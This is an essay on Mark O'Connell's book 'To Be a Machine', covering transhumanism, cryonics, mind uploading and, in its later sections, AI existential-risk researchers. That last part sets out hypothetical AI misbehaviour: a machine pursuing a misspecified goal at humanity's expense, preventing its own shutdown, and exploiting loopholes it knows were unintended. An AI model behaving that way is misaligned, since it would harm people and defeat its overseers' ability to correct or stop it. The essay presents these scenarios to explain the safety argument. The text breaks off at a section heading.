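# Mark O'Connell's "To Be a Machine" and his writing on AI risk

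## Who Mark O'Connell is and how the book was made

Mark O'Connell (born 1979) is an Irish author and journalist who lives in Dublin. He became known for *To Be a Machine* (2017), a reporter's account of transhumanism, the movement to use technology to overcome human limits, including ageing and death. One of its thirteen chapters is about people who fear that artificial intelligence could end humanity, and O'Connell has since written about AI again in newspaper columns.

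O'Connell finished a doctorate on John Banville's novels at Trinity College Dublin in 2011 and turned it into an academic study. As a critic, he wrote a books column for Slate, was on the staff of the online literary magazine The Millions, and contributed to the New Yorker's books blog. *To Be a Machine* was his first full-length book for general readers. He followed it with *Notes from an Apocalypse* (2020), on people's fears of civilisational collapse, and *A Thread of Violence* (2023), about the Irish murderer Malcolm Macarthur.

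### Transhumanism before O'Connell

The word "transhumanism" is older than the organised movement. The British biologist Julian Huxley used it in a 1957 essay for the hope that humanity could go beyond itself while remaining human, mostly through knowledge and better social conditions. *What Is Transhumanism?*, the introduction to a scholarly book on the subject, dates the movement's beginnings to the end of the 1960s and credits the modern use of the name to FM-2030, a futurist born Fereidoun Esfandiary, who renamed himself after the year he would turn 100. In 1990 Max More, an Oxford-educated philosopher, defined transhumanism as a class of philosophies of life that seek to continue and speed up the evolution of intelligent life past its human form.

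More's circle in California called themselves Extropians, after "extropy", their word for the opposite of entropy. Wired ran a feature on them in October 1994. According to The New Republic's *Inside the Tech Industry's Obsession With Immortality*, it portrayed them as aggressive individualists who expected technology to give them vastly larger intellects and memories. Jonathan Beckman reports in *The Great Hard Drive in the Sky* that More dropped the surname O'Connor because he thought Ireland was backward and wanted a name that stood for more life, intelligence and freedom.

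O'Connell opens the book by describing how he found More's "A Letter to Mother Nature" online. BBC Science Focus published these opening pages as an extract titled *What does it mean to be a machine?* In the letter, More thanks nature for her mostly solid work, complains about the faults she left in (disease, death, poor memory, weak impulse control) and announces seven amendments to "the human constitution". O'Connell thought the letter had "a whiff of madness" about it, and also that it exposed something about what people mean by reason. He came to see the movement as based on a belief that human beings are devices with a duty to become better ones. He spends most of the rest of the book arguing with that belief.

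He also wrote and then cut a Russian prehistory of transhumanism. It covered the cosmists, thinkers who wanted to abolish death generations before anyone had a computer. In an interview with Caspar Henderson for *The best books on Transhumanism*, he said he had spent a long time on them but dropped them because they broke up the flow and the philosopher John Gray had already covered them well. In the same interview, he credits the rocket theorist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky with a plan for each generation to dig up and revive the one before. That plan was Nikolai Fedorov's, and Fedorov's name is in the subtitle of the book O'Connell was recommending. He made this mistake in conversation, about material he had left out, so it counts for little against the book.

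### Why he wrote it

O'Connell first came across transhumanism about ten years before the book, when he wrote a short piece on it for Mongrel, a small Dublin magazine. In The Millions' interview *Mark O'Connell Doesn't Want to Be a Cyborg* (2017), he traced his interest to a story he heard at the time from the New Yorker writer Steve Coll. Coll had been at a Silicon Valley party with people who had joined Google at the start and become enormously rich by their early thirties. When asked what they wanted to do next, they all said, in one way or another, that they wanted to stay alive long enough to spend the money.

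O'Connell did not return to the subject until his son was born. He describes sitting in a Dublin maternity ward, reading about massacres in the newspaper and wondering whether it had been wise to bring a child into the world. His wife told him in those months that if she had known how much she would love the boy, she might not have had him. O'Connell says he is not a transhumanist. Having just felt how fragile a newborn is, he agrees with the movement that human existence as we get it is "a suboptimal system", but he disagrees with its remedy.

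O'Connell said in a Q&A on his Penguin Random House author page that he started out sceptical but never wanted simply to have his scepticism confirmed. He told The Millions that he had wanted to be won over. He never was, though he came to like many of the people he met. "They were all really, deeply human," he told Vice, and this had surprised him more than anything else.

### How the book works

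*To Be a Machine* follows O'Connell through a series of visits to conferences, laboratories and company offices, where he talks to the people he meets. He narrates in the first person and makes his own unease part of the story. He did most of the reporting in 2014 and 2015. According to The Humanist's review, he travelled for a year and a half in the United States and Europe.

Richland Library's catalogue entry for *To Be a Machine* lists all the chapters in order, and the one on AI-risk researchers, "Talkin' AI Existential Risk Blues", is sixth. The first, "System Crash", contains the definition and the maternity ward. "An Encounter" covers a meeting with Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher on human enhancement. "A Visitation" describes a visit to Alcor, a company near Phoenix that practises cryonics, which means storing dead bodies or heads at very low temperature in the hope of reviving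 them later. "Once Out of Nature" is about mind uploading, the copying of a person's mind from the brain to a computer. The fifth chapter, "A Short Note on the Singularity", is about the predicted point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and transforms or absorbs human life.

After "A Short Note on the First Robots" the book moves to a Pentagon robotics contest ("Mere Machines"), people near Pittsburgh who implant devices under their own skin ("Biology and Its Discontents"), transhumanism's relationship with religion ("Faith") and the life-extension business ("Please Solve Death"). "The Wanderlodge of Eternal Life" describes a road trip in a coffin-shaped bus with Zoltan Istvan, who ran for US president in 2016 on a promise to defeat death. "A Short Note on Endings and Beginnings" closes the book. The people who worry about AI therefore appear alongside frozen heads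 and uploaded minds, and a reader who has been amused for five chapters may well find them funny too.

O'Connell told The Millions that he was "tormented for a while" by his lack of a scientific background, which left him without proper grounds to judge whether what he heard was lunacy. He could feel that a claim must be wrong but "didn't have the skill set to rationally pick apart these arguments". In the Irish Times interview *Who wants to live forever?*, he said he was often aware of being "the stupidest person in the room". Over time, he told The Millions, he persuaded himself that he was perhaps the best person to write the book because he knew nothing about the subject, and that the topic perhaps needed a literary sensibility more than a scientific one. He admitted that this sounded "slightly self-serving".

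It is a bit self-serving, but it has some merit. Spending a day with someone who wants to live for ever is a good way to learn why, and better than reading a technical paper. People may also tell a friendly outsider things they would keep from colleagues. Aiden O'Reilly, reviewing *To Be a Machine*, remarks that the scientists confided lofty ambitions to O'Connell and would presumably speak more carefully in front of a peer review panel. It also helps that O'Connell has a critic's ear for language. He notices that his subjects talk of "solving" the brain and death, as though each were a puzzle, and that Alcor's staff call a severed head a "cephalon".

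The method is much weaker for judging whether any of it would work. O'Connell does consult experts, including a sceptical neuroscientist who told him that a brain is less like a collection of data than like a shoal of fish. That is a vivid reason to doubt uploading, but he has no way to weigh it against the uploaders' reply, and he doesn't give his readers one. More often, he follows an argument step by step, finds no fault in it, reaches a conclusion that seems to him insane, and calls the result "magical rationalism". This is an honest account of his reaction, but it doesn't settle whether the argument is sound. A strange conclusion may rest on a false premise or may be true, and telling which takes the knowledge he says he lacked. Whether the conclusion is true matters little to most readers in the case of cryonics, but it matters a great deal for the claim that AI could kill everyone.

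The book's selection of people is also a problem. O'Connell told Henderson that he concentrated on people who call themselves transhumanists, although he kept meeting others in Silicon Valley who shared the ideas without the label. He also said he left out some women he had interviewed because they "weren't quite as strong characters" as the rest. Ray Kurzweil, the Google engineer who did most to popularise the Singularity, never gave him an interview, so the book takes Kurzweil's ideas from his writings. A writer is entitled to choose vivid people, but those in the book are not a representative sample of the movement, still less of AI research.

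O'Connell might answer that he was never trying to assess the technology. He told Henderson that he cared less about whether transhumanism was the future than about what it showed of the present. Borrowing a phrase from the novelist J. G. Ballard, he called transhumanism an "extreme metaphor" for the fear of death and for where capitalism seemed to be heading.

### Prizes, a stage version and the reviews

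Doubleday published the book in the United States on 28 February 2017, and Granta published it in Britain the same year. It was shortlisted in 2017 for both the Baillie Gifford Prize for non-fiction and the Royal Society's science book prize. The second shortlisting was surprising, since O'Connell had worried so much about his science. On 30 April 2018 the book won the £30,000 Wellcome Book Prize, for fiction or non-fiction on a theme of health or medicine. The shortlist had six books, according to The Irish Times' report *Mark O'Connell wins £30,000 Wellcome Book Prize for 'To Be a Machine'*. Edmund de Waal, the artist and writer who chaired the judges, called O'Connell's book "passionate, entertaining and cogent" and praised it for bringing questions about mortality and being human into focus. He predicted that it would "start conversations and deepen debates". None of these reasons concerns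 the accuracy of the science, so the prize is not evidence of it.

O'Connell also won the Rooney Prize for Irish Literature in 2019. In 2020 the theatre company Dead Centre adapted the book for the Dublin Theatre Festival as *To Be a Machine (Version 1.0)*, with Jack Gleeson playing O'Connell. The audience could watch only online because of the pandemic.

Reviewers mostly admired the prose but disagreed about whether O'Connell portrays his subjects fairly. Nicole Clark, in the Los Angeles Review of Books' *To Be a Machine by Mark O'Connell*, wrote that the subjects "read like caricatures" and that O'Connell made every transhumanist look like an extremist. She thought this was both unfair and risky, because a movement that nobody takes seriously can get its policies through unnoticed. But Rob Doyle wrote in The Stinging Fly that O'Connell's empathy kept the book from turning into "a mere parade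 of eccentrics". Beckman also thought O'Connell treats his subjects fairly, but teased him for a formula in which he questions a man with strange beliefs, has a small epiphany about being human and then finds comfort in his baby son.

Istvan, whom O'Connell portrays as comically as anyone, gave the book a good review on Amazon. This is only weak support for Doyle's view, because Istvan was a candidate seeking publicity, and had toured America in a coffin-shaped bus to get it. Clark's complaint is more convincing about the group than about the individual portraits, since O'Connell is kind to nearly everyone he meets but chose his subjects partly for how well they would work as characters.

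The complaints about depth are more consistent. Matthew Parkinson-Bennett, in the Dublin Review of Books' *Thinking Machines* (2017), enjoyed the portraits but kept wanting O'Connell to "dig deeper" into the philosophy and especially the ethics. The Humanist's reviewer thought the comparison of transhumanism with religion was a conventional one that many transhumanists already take for granted, but tolerated the book's "lack of intellectual originality" for the sake of its places and people. Clark did not find the comparison revealing either, though Doyle did and enjoyed O'Connell's sensitivity to old religious longings.

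Olga Rachello, in The New Atlantis' *Lives of the Immortalists*, called the book "deeply honest" but wanted more on workers whom machines had already replaced or soon would. O'Connell himself told The Irish Times in March 2017 that the effect on employment was the one thing that had left him truly frightened after writing the book. He also made a fairly confident forecast to The Millions that AI would come and would displace "huge numbers of workers", though he said in the same interview that he was no "prognosticator of the future".

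## The transhumanists he met and his case against seeing people as machines

The transhumanists O'Connell met disagree about methods, but most of them reason in the same way. They believe that death is unacceptable and that a person is a kind of machine. Since engineers can repair, improve or replace machines, they conclude that death is a fault somebody ought to fix. Natasha Vita-More, who chairs Humanity+ and is married to Max More, says in the book that she has "no regard for death", as quoted in The New Atlantis.

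O'Connell told the podcaster Gerry Gaffney (2017), in *Transhumanism, immanence and existential risk*, that transhumanism can't take root in people unless they already see themselves as machines of some kind. But that can mean several things. A heart surgeon treats the body as a mechanism that breaks down for physical reasons, and hardly anyone objects. It is a much bigger claim that a person is the information in a brain, which Philosophy Now identifies as the assumption behind the most popular version of mind uploading. A third idea, which neither of these implies, is that people are worth only as much as they can compute. O'Connell tends to treat these ideas as one, and his objections work much better against some of them than others.

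### Cryonics at Alcor

Max More was running Alcor when O'Connell visited its building in Scottsdale, outside Phoenix. It then held 117 "patients", according to Brian Dillon's review for 4Columns, and most were only heads, because a head costs less to store. Alcor hopes future medicine will repair both the original illness and the damage from storage. O'Connell told The Irish Times that the preferred plan was to upload the brain into a new body and throw the old one away.

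In Alcor's account of the procedure, a team waits near the dying person around the clock. Once a doctor or nurse has pronounced legal death, the team puts the body in ice water, restarts the circulation with a mechanical chest compressor and injects drugs to protect the brain. Surgeons then wash out the blood and, over about three hours, replace it with a medical antifreeze. Cold nitrogen gas brings the body below −124°C in roughly three more hours. Where the antifreeze has penetrated properly, the tissue vitrifies, meaning it sets like glass without forming ice. The body cools to −196°C over the next two weeks and stays in a vacuum flask of liquid nitrogen.

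O'Connell gave the price of cryopreserving a head as $80,000 and a whole body as $200,000, usually paid from life insurance. Alcor's *Required Costs and Cryopreservation Funding Minimums* listed the same minimums in 2022, with $115,000 of the whole-body fee going into a trust for long-term care. By September 2025 the whole-body minimum was $220,000, according to *The Total Cost of Biostasis*.

No one has ever revived a person, or any complex animal, after the full procedure. In *Brain Freeze*, Song and Dever explain that freezing works well for single cells, but a kidney fails after thawing even when most of its cells survive, because ice breaks the connections between them. Delay also does harm. When cryonics researchers Mike Darwin and Jerry Leaf left cats for 30 minutes after their hearts stopped, an electron microscope showed extensive damage to the synapses, the junctions between nerve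 cells. Song, who won prizes for preserving a rabbit's brain and a pig's, still thinks the best current techniques can keep all the information that makes someone who they are, in a form nobody can yet read. This is a reasonable position, but preserving that information is still far from reviving a person.

O'Connell compares signing up with Alcor to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is rational to believe in God because a believer may gain eternal happiness and has little to lose. An Alcor customer might come back to life, which is impossible after burial. He told Gaffney that not all of Alcor's customers are convinced it will work.

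The comparison with Pascal's wager is a good one, but the value of cryonics is easier to estimate than the value of heaven. If the chance of revival is one in a thousand, a figure nobody has good evidence for or against, a $200,000 contract costs $200 million per expected revival. Whether that is worth paying depends on how long and how good the second life would be, and on what else the money could do. The wager becomes irresistible only if the buyer treats the reward as infinite, as Pascal did.

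The bodies also have to stay cold. The philosopher John Gray (2017), in *Dear Google, please solve death*, recalls asking some Californian cryonicists in the 1980s how they could count on a century of uninterrupted refrigeration, given the wars and financial crashes of the previous hundred years. They looked at him blankly. His concern was reasonable, since the Cryonics Society of California, which froze the first person in 1967, relied on relatives to keep up the payments, and all but one of its clients thawed when it folded, as Song and Dever recount. Alcor takes its money up front for this reason, which protects against relatives who stop paying but not against wars.

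### Copying a mind

Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg described to O'Connell a "nice scenario" for humanity that ended in whole brain emulation, the proposed method of mind uploading. Randal Koene, who founded Carboncopies to pursue it, dislikes the word "uploading" because it suggests a self moving from one place to another. According to How We Get To Next's *Would You Like to Be Uploaded to a Computer When You Die?*, Koene wants a complete working duplicate of a mind that could run on any suitable hardware, including a new body.

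The first step is to scan the brain. Song and Dever describe how neuroscientists do this with small samples, in a process that destroys the original. The neuroscientists fix the tissue with formaldehyde, stain it with heavy metals, harden it in epoxy, and cut it with a diamond knife into slices at most 90 nanometres thick, so one nerve cell body spans about a thousand slices. An electron microscope photographs each slice.

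The next step is mapping, which means following every nerve cell through the stack of pictures and recording what it connects to. But a wiring diagram may leave out too much, because nerve cells also affect one another outside their synapses. Scientific American's *Would You Live Forever (If You Could)?* reports that the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung has argued that if those effects are essential, an upload might need to include every atom. The last step is to turn the map into a program that behaves as the brain did, including how it changes as it learns, and run it. A computer could then run the mind much faster than the brain did. The book explains this attraction by comparing neurons, which fire about 200 times a second, with transistors, which switch billions of times a second.

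The sceptical neuroscientist's comparison to a shoal of fish doesn't quite rule this out, since programmers often simulate shoals. But it does show that a copy would have to capture how the fish respond to each other as well as where they are.

If mind uploading worked, an upload that remembered your life would be the same person as you by John Locke's test. Matthew Parkinson-Bennett, in the Dublin Review of Books, recalls Locke's story of a prince whose memories pass into a cobbler's body. For Locke, the man in the cobbler's body is now the prince. But a computer could run two uploads of you. Both would remember being you, but they would go on to lead different lives, and they can't both be one person. And if a future scanner left the brain intact, you could meet your own upload and would still die eventually.

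Koene's side compares a mind to music, which stays the same whether it is on a CD or an MP3. The analogy works as an argument that a pattern can survive a change of material. But it doesn't address what happens to the person who was copied, because a CD is not a person and nobody is harmed if it gets scratched. An uploader can reply that a successor with all one's memories and attachments is good enough, whether or not it is strictly the same person. Some people would accept that and others wouldn't, and brain scanning can't show which of them is right.

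O'Connell objects instead that uploaders start from strict materialism, with the mind arising from physical interactions in the brain, and end up believing that mind and matter can be separated. Gray agrees and traces the idea to Plato and the Gnostics. Gabrielle Bellot, who interviewed O'Connell for Literary Hub, doesn't think that mapping a brain commits anyone to believing in a separate soul, and she seems to be right. A novel can move from paper to a screen, but it always needs some physical medium. Gray is also right that uploaded minds would die if their computers failed, but this shows only that they would be mortal. Calling the idea dualist doesn't answer the harder question of whether a running copy would feel anything.

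### Living long enough to live longer

Aubrey de Grey, a British gerontologist, wants to keep the body and repair it. He has said that the first person who will live to 1,000 is already alive, according to *Mark O'Connell's Journey Among the Immortalists* in The Ringer. He bases this claim on "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds more than a year of life expectancy every year.

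Take someone with 20 years left, and suppose that medicine adds 1.2 years to that figure annually. Ten years use up 10 and add 12, so the person now has 22 years left, two more than at the start. In general, if *g* is the yearly gain, the years remaining after *t* years are

20 + (*g* − 1)*t*.

If treatments add 1.2 years of life expectancy every year, a person's remaining life expectancy keeps growing. If they add only 0.2, someone who starts with 20 years left dies after 25, having gained five years. De Grey therefore needs only treatments that keep today's sixty-year-olds alive until better ones arrive, and a cure for ageing can come later.

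The arithmetic is sound, but *g* has to rise above 1 and stay there, and the gain has to reach people who are already old. Saving more infants raises average life expectancy but does nothing for a sixty-year-old. Even then people wouldn't be immortal, since, as Parkinson-Bennett points out, those who never aged would eventually die by accident or violence.

De Grey also has a moral argument. He tells O'Connell that each day he brings forward the defeat of ageing saves a hundred thousand lives, which he likens to "30 September 11ths every week", as Vice quotes him. The comparison understates his case, because a hundred thousand deaths is more than thirty September 11ths every day. O'Connell told The Ringer that he had never met anyone who was both such an amazing salesman and such an absolute believer in what he was selling. That is a good reason to think de Grey is honest, but it has no bearing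 on *g*.

### From the Singularity to the Immortality Bus

Ray Kurzweil extends the view of people as machines to everything else. He has suggested 2045 as the date of the Singularity, and he expects the non-biological part of human intelligence to be trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence by the end of the century. In O'Connell's summary, most of the universe eventually becomes a computer, after some 14 billion years of being useless. O'Connell describes a documentary in which Kurzweil talks about his father's death, then looks out at the sea and remarks on how much computation is going on in the water. O'Connell calls this "algorithmic immanence", after the religious idea of a god present throughout nature. He told Gaffney he found it slightly moving that Kurzweil could look at the sea, an old literary symbol of death, and see processing power.

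Tim Cannon, the leading figure at Grindhouse Wetware, the biohackers' company near Pittsburgh, didn't want to wait for 2045. He had a device the size of a mobile phone sewn into his arm. It sent his temperature to a laptop, which turned on the heating when he got cold. O'Connell wondered why he didn't just get up and turn it on himself. Cannon states the machine view more starkly than anyone else in the book. He thinks people have a "magic-in-the-meat mentality", a belief that whatever is natural to the body is more real. He also thinks that "all bodies are the wrong body", and he told O'Connell that most people make the mistake of "anthropomorphizing themselves".

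In the DARPA Robotics Challenge, run by the Pentagon's research agency, teams tried to make machines do what people do. Robots had to get out of a vehicle, open doors and pull levers, as rescuers might after a disaster. Of the 24 that competed in the final in Pomona, California, in June 2015, only a few got through the course on their feet, according to Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust*. *Watch the world’s most nimble robots suffer spectacular faceplants* (Kedmey and Fitzpatrick, 2015) covered the ones that fell. The South Korean team KAIST won the $2 million prize.

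O'Connell laughed at the robots' falls. He thought this was partly because the robots resembled people and partly because they reflected "the strange sense in which humans were themselves mere machines", as quoted in the Los Angeles Review of Books. This concedes a lot to the view he argues against. At an exhibition next door, a man looking after a prototype house robot told him how hard it was "to solve the problem of hugging". That was a fair comment on robotics in 2015, but a task that is hard for machines may not stay hard for long, and O'Connell sensibly doesn't rest his case on it.

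Zoltan Istvan turns this reasoning into politics. He drove his coffin-shaped Immortality Bus across the country to deliver a "Transhumanist Bill of Rights", and he regards resistance to immortality as a civil rights problem. He also suggested that Los Angeles should spend its wheelchair-access money on robotic exoskeletons instead. Disabled people were furious, and O'Connell writes that Istvan seemed genuinely not to understand why. If every human body is defective, a wheelchair user just has one more fault to fix, and the kerb that keeps her off the pavement no longer counts as part of the problem. The episode is minor, but it is the book's clearest example of someone making a bad decision about actual people because he sees them as machines.

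### O'Connell's objections

O'Connell's first objection is historical and comes from a paper by the computer scientist John Daugman, who observed that people tend to explain themselves through the leading technology of their time. The four humours drew on ancient waterworks, the idea of the body as clockwork drew on Renaissance clockmaking, and Freud's pressures and releases drew on the steam engine. Now that we have computers, we think we are software. In The Irish Times, O'Connell called this a recurring "category error" and attributed it to spending too much time with a computer.

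But the failure of earlier metaphors doesn't prove that the present one is false. Some machine comparisons turn out to be correct, such as describing the heart as a pump. The computer is also a better comparison than the steam engine was, because nerve cells pass signals to one another and brains use them to work things out. O'Connell more or less grants this. He told The Millions that all thought about ourselves is metaphorical, "human spirit" included, and that the computer is "as good as any" image we have. The essay *Killed by Bad Philosophy* makes the opposite complaint to his, imagining our grandchildren concluding that we died needlessly because we could never accept that we were physical machines. The earlier failures are still a good reason for caution, especially about going from "brains compute" to "a person is a file".

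O'Connell's argument about value is stronger. If we measure ourselves by how well we compute, he told The Millions, "we're always going to lose to machines in the end". In the book he describes people being "versioned out", the way every device is eventually replaced by a better one. He told Gaffney that Elon Musk's plan for a mesh of electronics over the brain made sense only to someone who already thought this way. Musk expects AI to make people obsolete, so he proposes that they merge with it. O'Connell described the result to Literary Hub as "techno-Darwinism", which ends with us embracing our own obsolescence.

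This is an argument against a way of valuing people, and it doesn't show that the machine view is false. Someone could believe that people are entirely machines and still think that a slow child matters as much as a fast computer. The argument also misses some of its targets, such as de Grey, who counts lives regardless of how clever people are. It fits Kurzweil much better, and perhaps employers better still. O'Connell says that while writing the book he began to see himself this way, both in a huge Texas supermarket that funnelled him towards the till and at his desk, where he fretted about his output. For a while he took a "smart drug" made partly from artichokes, which he now thinks was probably a placebo.

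Arguing against Cannon, O'Connell told the biohackers that his love for his son was largely a bodily experience, and he described the boy's slender shoulders and soft neck. Cannon replied that he knew those feelings too but wasn't attached to any part of his body. Elsewhere in the book, O'Connell realises that he never loved his wife and son more than when he thought of them as mammals. His account of this love doesn't settle what people are, and he himself describes the feeling as a quickening of "the machinery of the heart". But it is an excellent reason to refuse to be uploaded, because a father who loves a small warm body would lose a great deal if both of them became data, however accurate the copying. It is not a reason to turn down de Grey's treatments, which would give him more years of that bodily love.

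Finally, O'Connell compares transhumanism to religion. He begins the book with the Fall, the story that humans were meant for something better and lost it, and he hears the same disappointment in More's letter to Mother Nature. He finds the remedy in the Gnostics, early religious thinkers who believed that a lesser, evil god had made the body and that the spirit had to escape it. Most transhumanists hate the comparison. O'Connell attended a conference on transhumanism and religion in Piedmont, California, that was nearly empty, and he was told that the subject was taboo. When pressed, though, transhumanists admit the resemblance but say the crucial difference is that technology may actually deliver what religion only promised.

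It is a good reply, because the age of a wish has no bearing on whether anyone can grant it. O'Connell's own list of people who tried to escape the human condition and failed includes Daedalus, with his "improvised wings", yet people have since learned to fly. The comparison is more useful as a warning about evidence, because people who badly want to live for ever are likely to judge plans for doing so generously. Nicole Clark, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, thought the better parallel was that believers of both kinds put their faith in something unproven and will accept bad arguments for it.

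### Where his sympathy lies

Gray complains that O'Connell never gives reasons for rejecting the transhumanists' attitudes. That is too harsh, given what O'Connell says about value and about his son, but he partly concedes the point. When The Irish Times asked whether he would like to live for ever in a computer, he said that he would rather be dead but couldn't "quite intellectually justify it".

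His case is weakest on death. He asked Istvan whether life doesn't get its meaning from the fact that it ends. In Next Big Idea Club's *Would You Become a Computer If It Meant You Could Live Forever?*, he said the transhumanists were so extreme that they had pushed him into "defending death", which he hadn't expected to do. He told Gaffney that he had started, as they did, from the feeling that death is unacceptable, and he hoped the book never lost that. If brevity were what made a life precious, the fragility of his newborn son should have consoled him, but it horrified him.

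O'Connell suspects that he is calm about dying because he is in his mid-thirties. His father, a 73-year-old pharmacist, thought the transhumanists might be onto something and that a few extra years would be nice. When O'Connell's small son asked what happens when people die, the boy's mother had no heaven to offer. She told him that his father was writing about people who believed death would end, so the boy might never have to worry about it, and O'Connell says this worked.

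## His reporting on AI-risk researchers and his doubts about their fears

Nate Soares also hoped to outlive his body, but he expected artificial intelligence to kill him first. When O'Connell met him, Soares was in his mid-twenties and had just become executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley that studies how advanced AI might cause a catastrophe and how to prevent it. He had left a well-paid software engineering job at Google the year before. O'Connell describes the meeting in *If Silicon Valley Types Are Scared of A.I., Should We Be?* (2017), which he adapted from the book for Slate.

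O'Connell had been reading warnings about AI in the newspapers. Elon Musk had compared building it to "summoning the demon". Stephen Hawking had written that it would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last. Peter Thiel, the investor, thought people worried too much about climate change and too little about AI. O'Connell was struck that the alarm came from "the very people who personify our culture's reverence for machines". Several institutes had also taken up what they called existential risk. O'Connell defines this as the annihilation of the species, though researchers normally include a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The scientific advisers of one institute, the Future of Life Institute in Boston, included Musk, Hawking and, "for some reason", the actors Alan Alda and Morgan Freeman.

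Soares, wearing odd socks, no shoes and a T-shirt that read "NATE THE GREAT", met O'Connell in a nearly empty office. He tapped his forehead and said that for now a human being could run only on "this quantity of meat". He hoped superintelligence would change that. He said it would also take over science and invention, and might solve in days or hours problems that people had failed to solve for centuries.

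But he thought that probably no one would live to see it. "I do think that this is the shit that's going to kill me," he told O'Connell, then added "all of us". By his count, fewer than ten people in the world worked full time on AI safety, four of them in that building, while billions of dollars went into making AI more capable. He was "somewhat optimistic" that further advances would frighten the field into action, but he thought that without people like him pushing, "the default path is surely doom".

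Soares wrote technical work on questions such as how a machine might learn what people value, though Max Read, reviewing the book in Vice's *February's Best Books, Gadgets, and VR Systems*, joked that it wasn't clear what Soares did apart from giving apocalyptic quotes to reporters.

### How a machine could do harm without malice

O'Connell got the clearest account of the danger from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard university textbook on AI. Russell had him read a 1960 passage by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who warned that if we can't interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want. Russell also liked the story of King Midas, who wanted the power to turn things into gold but carelessly asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and so lost his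 food and then his child.

The argument begins with someone giving a very capable machine a goal and the means to pursue it. The machine looks for the plan that best achieves the goal. But the stated goal leaves out things people care about, because nobody thought to mention them, so the machine will sacrifice them whenever doing so helps. If it is also too fast or clever for anyone to stop, the result is a disaster that neither people nor the machine intended.

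In the book's example, which O'Connell credited to Russell when he spoke to Vice, someone tells an AI to eliminate cancer. Suppose it ranks its plans by how few people will have cancer a century from now. An excellent treatment might still leave a million cases, so killing everyone, which leaves none, ranks first. The ranking doesn't count the deaths. Forbidding the AI to kill doesn't help much, since it could sterilise everybody and get nearly the same score, and each further rule would also exclude one terrible plan but leave others available.

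The other famous case comes from the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) was the only book on Soares's desk. In it, an AI set to make as many paperclips as possible converts the whole planet into paperclips and paperclip factories. In the cancer example, killing people directly achieves the AI's goal. The paperclip AI's goal has nothing to do with people, but they die because they and everything they live on are useful material. This makes the danger much more general, since almost any goal is easier to achieve with more material and energy.

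Almost any goal is easier for a machine to achieve if nobody switches it off. A paperclip maker that has been turned off makes no paperclips, so it has a reason to prevent that even without a fear of death. Piero Scaruffi, in a review on his own website, notes that the book covers the worry about self-improving machines that Stephen Omohundro raised in his 2008 essay "The Basic A.I. Drives".

A machine could understand what people meant by an instruction and still not act on it, just as a good tax lawyer understands what parliament intended and looks for the loophole anyway. This answers an obvious objection, that a machine clever enough to exterminate humanity would know that nobody meant that by curing cancer. O'Connell's answer to Vice was that computers are "incredibly intelligent, but they're also incredibly stupid", though the argument doesn't require them to be stupid.

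Russell told O'Connell that people needed to define exactly what they wanted from the technology. Russell later abandoned that approach, and in *Human Compatible* (2019), which Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* discusses at length, he proposes machines that start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behavior. Such a machine would have a reason to let someone switch it off, because the attempt would be a sign that it had misunderstood what that person wanted.

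### Heaven and hell

O'Connell reacted to this argument much as he had to the transhumanists' other ideas, none of which was "completely illogical", he told The Millions. He told The Ringer that the people who feared AI were "incredibly rational", but that he sat there thinking "these people are nuts". He doesn't dispute any step of their reasoning, so his doubts are about why anyone would believe in the risk rather than whether it is real.

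O'Connell was suspicious of the fear, first, because it looked so much like religion. Many of the people who expect AI to destroy humanity also expect it to make us immortal if it doesn't. "It's either heaven or hell, you know?" he said to Gaffney. In the book he calls this a "ludicrous binary eschatology", eschatology being the branch of theology that deals with death, judgement and the end of the world. In this secular version, technology brings either salvation or damnation. In the book's epigraph, from Don DeLillo's *White Noise*, technology likewise creates "an appetite for immortality" and "threatens extinction".

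A more ordinary explanation for the resemblance is that anyone who thinks a technology will be enormously powerful will expect it to do enormous good or enormous harm, depending on how well people control it. Nuclear physics inspired hopes of limitless energy and fears of burnt cities, and the fears weren't false just because they sounded like the Book of Revelation. O'Connell partly accepts this, and told The Ringer that holding both beliefs was "not completely irrational".

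The comparison is a better argument against the certainty of paradise. O'Connell reports that Soares believed a state of "digital grace" would inevitably follow if machines didn't annihilate us. That leaves out many other possibilities. AI could put millions of people out of work, make a few owners very rich, or turn out to be useful but rather disappointing. O'Connell worried more about what job his son would do. People who predict only two outcomes ought to explain why nothing in between is likely. Doubts about the paradise don't make disaster any less likely, but they do give people less reason to risk it.

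O'Connell did not want the paradise that transhumanists predict. He told Vice that a future of disembodied minds sounded "completely hellish", and that he was too worried about the best case to worry about the worst. He also admits that extinction appealed to his "fatalistic disposition" in a way that salvation by technology never could. That appeal is a reason to distrust his judgment when he finds doom convincing, if wanting paradise is a reason to distrust transhumanists who predict it.

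### Programmers as the only saviours

If the world's survival depends on whether code is good or bad, programmers are the most important people alive. O'Connell told Gaffney that this thinking seemed to him an extension of Silicon Valley's belief that an app can save the world. In the book, he wonders whether the whole idea is a "narcissistic fantasy of heroism and control".

O'Connell hears the fantasy in Soares's phrase "default path", which stayed with him on the train back under the bay. He later learned that it was a programming term for the list of directories where an operating system looks for the files it has to run. From this he concludes that Soares saw the world as a system of commands, and that his apocalypse was the sort a programmer would imagine. The reading is ingenious, but it relies heavily on two words. In ordinary English, the default is what happens if nobody does anything,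 and Soares may have meant no more than that.

The charge of vanity is stronger. Soares told a visiting journalist that his cause was the most important thing in the world "by some distance" and that nearly half the people working on it were down the corridor. Anyone who says that should expect some skepticism. But a real and neglected problem would also have only a few people working on it at first. And the people who make a technology safe are usually those who understand it, as with structural engineers and bridges.

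MIRI's leaders no longer think programmers can deal with the risk from AI on their own, and their plan, whatever its flaws, relies on politicians and diplomats. The Irish Times' *Going to hell in a handcart pushed by sentient AI* reports that Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, want treaties like those on nuclear weapons and say governments must be ready to enforce them, "even if that involves air-striking a data centre". Soares has been to the US Capitol to lobby for this.

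### The industry's money

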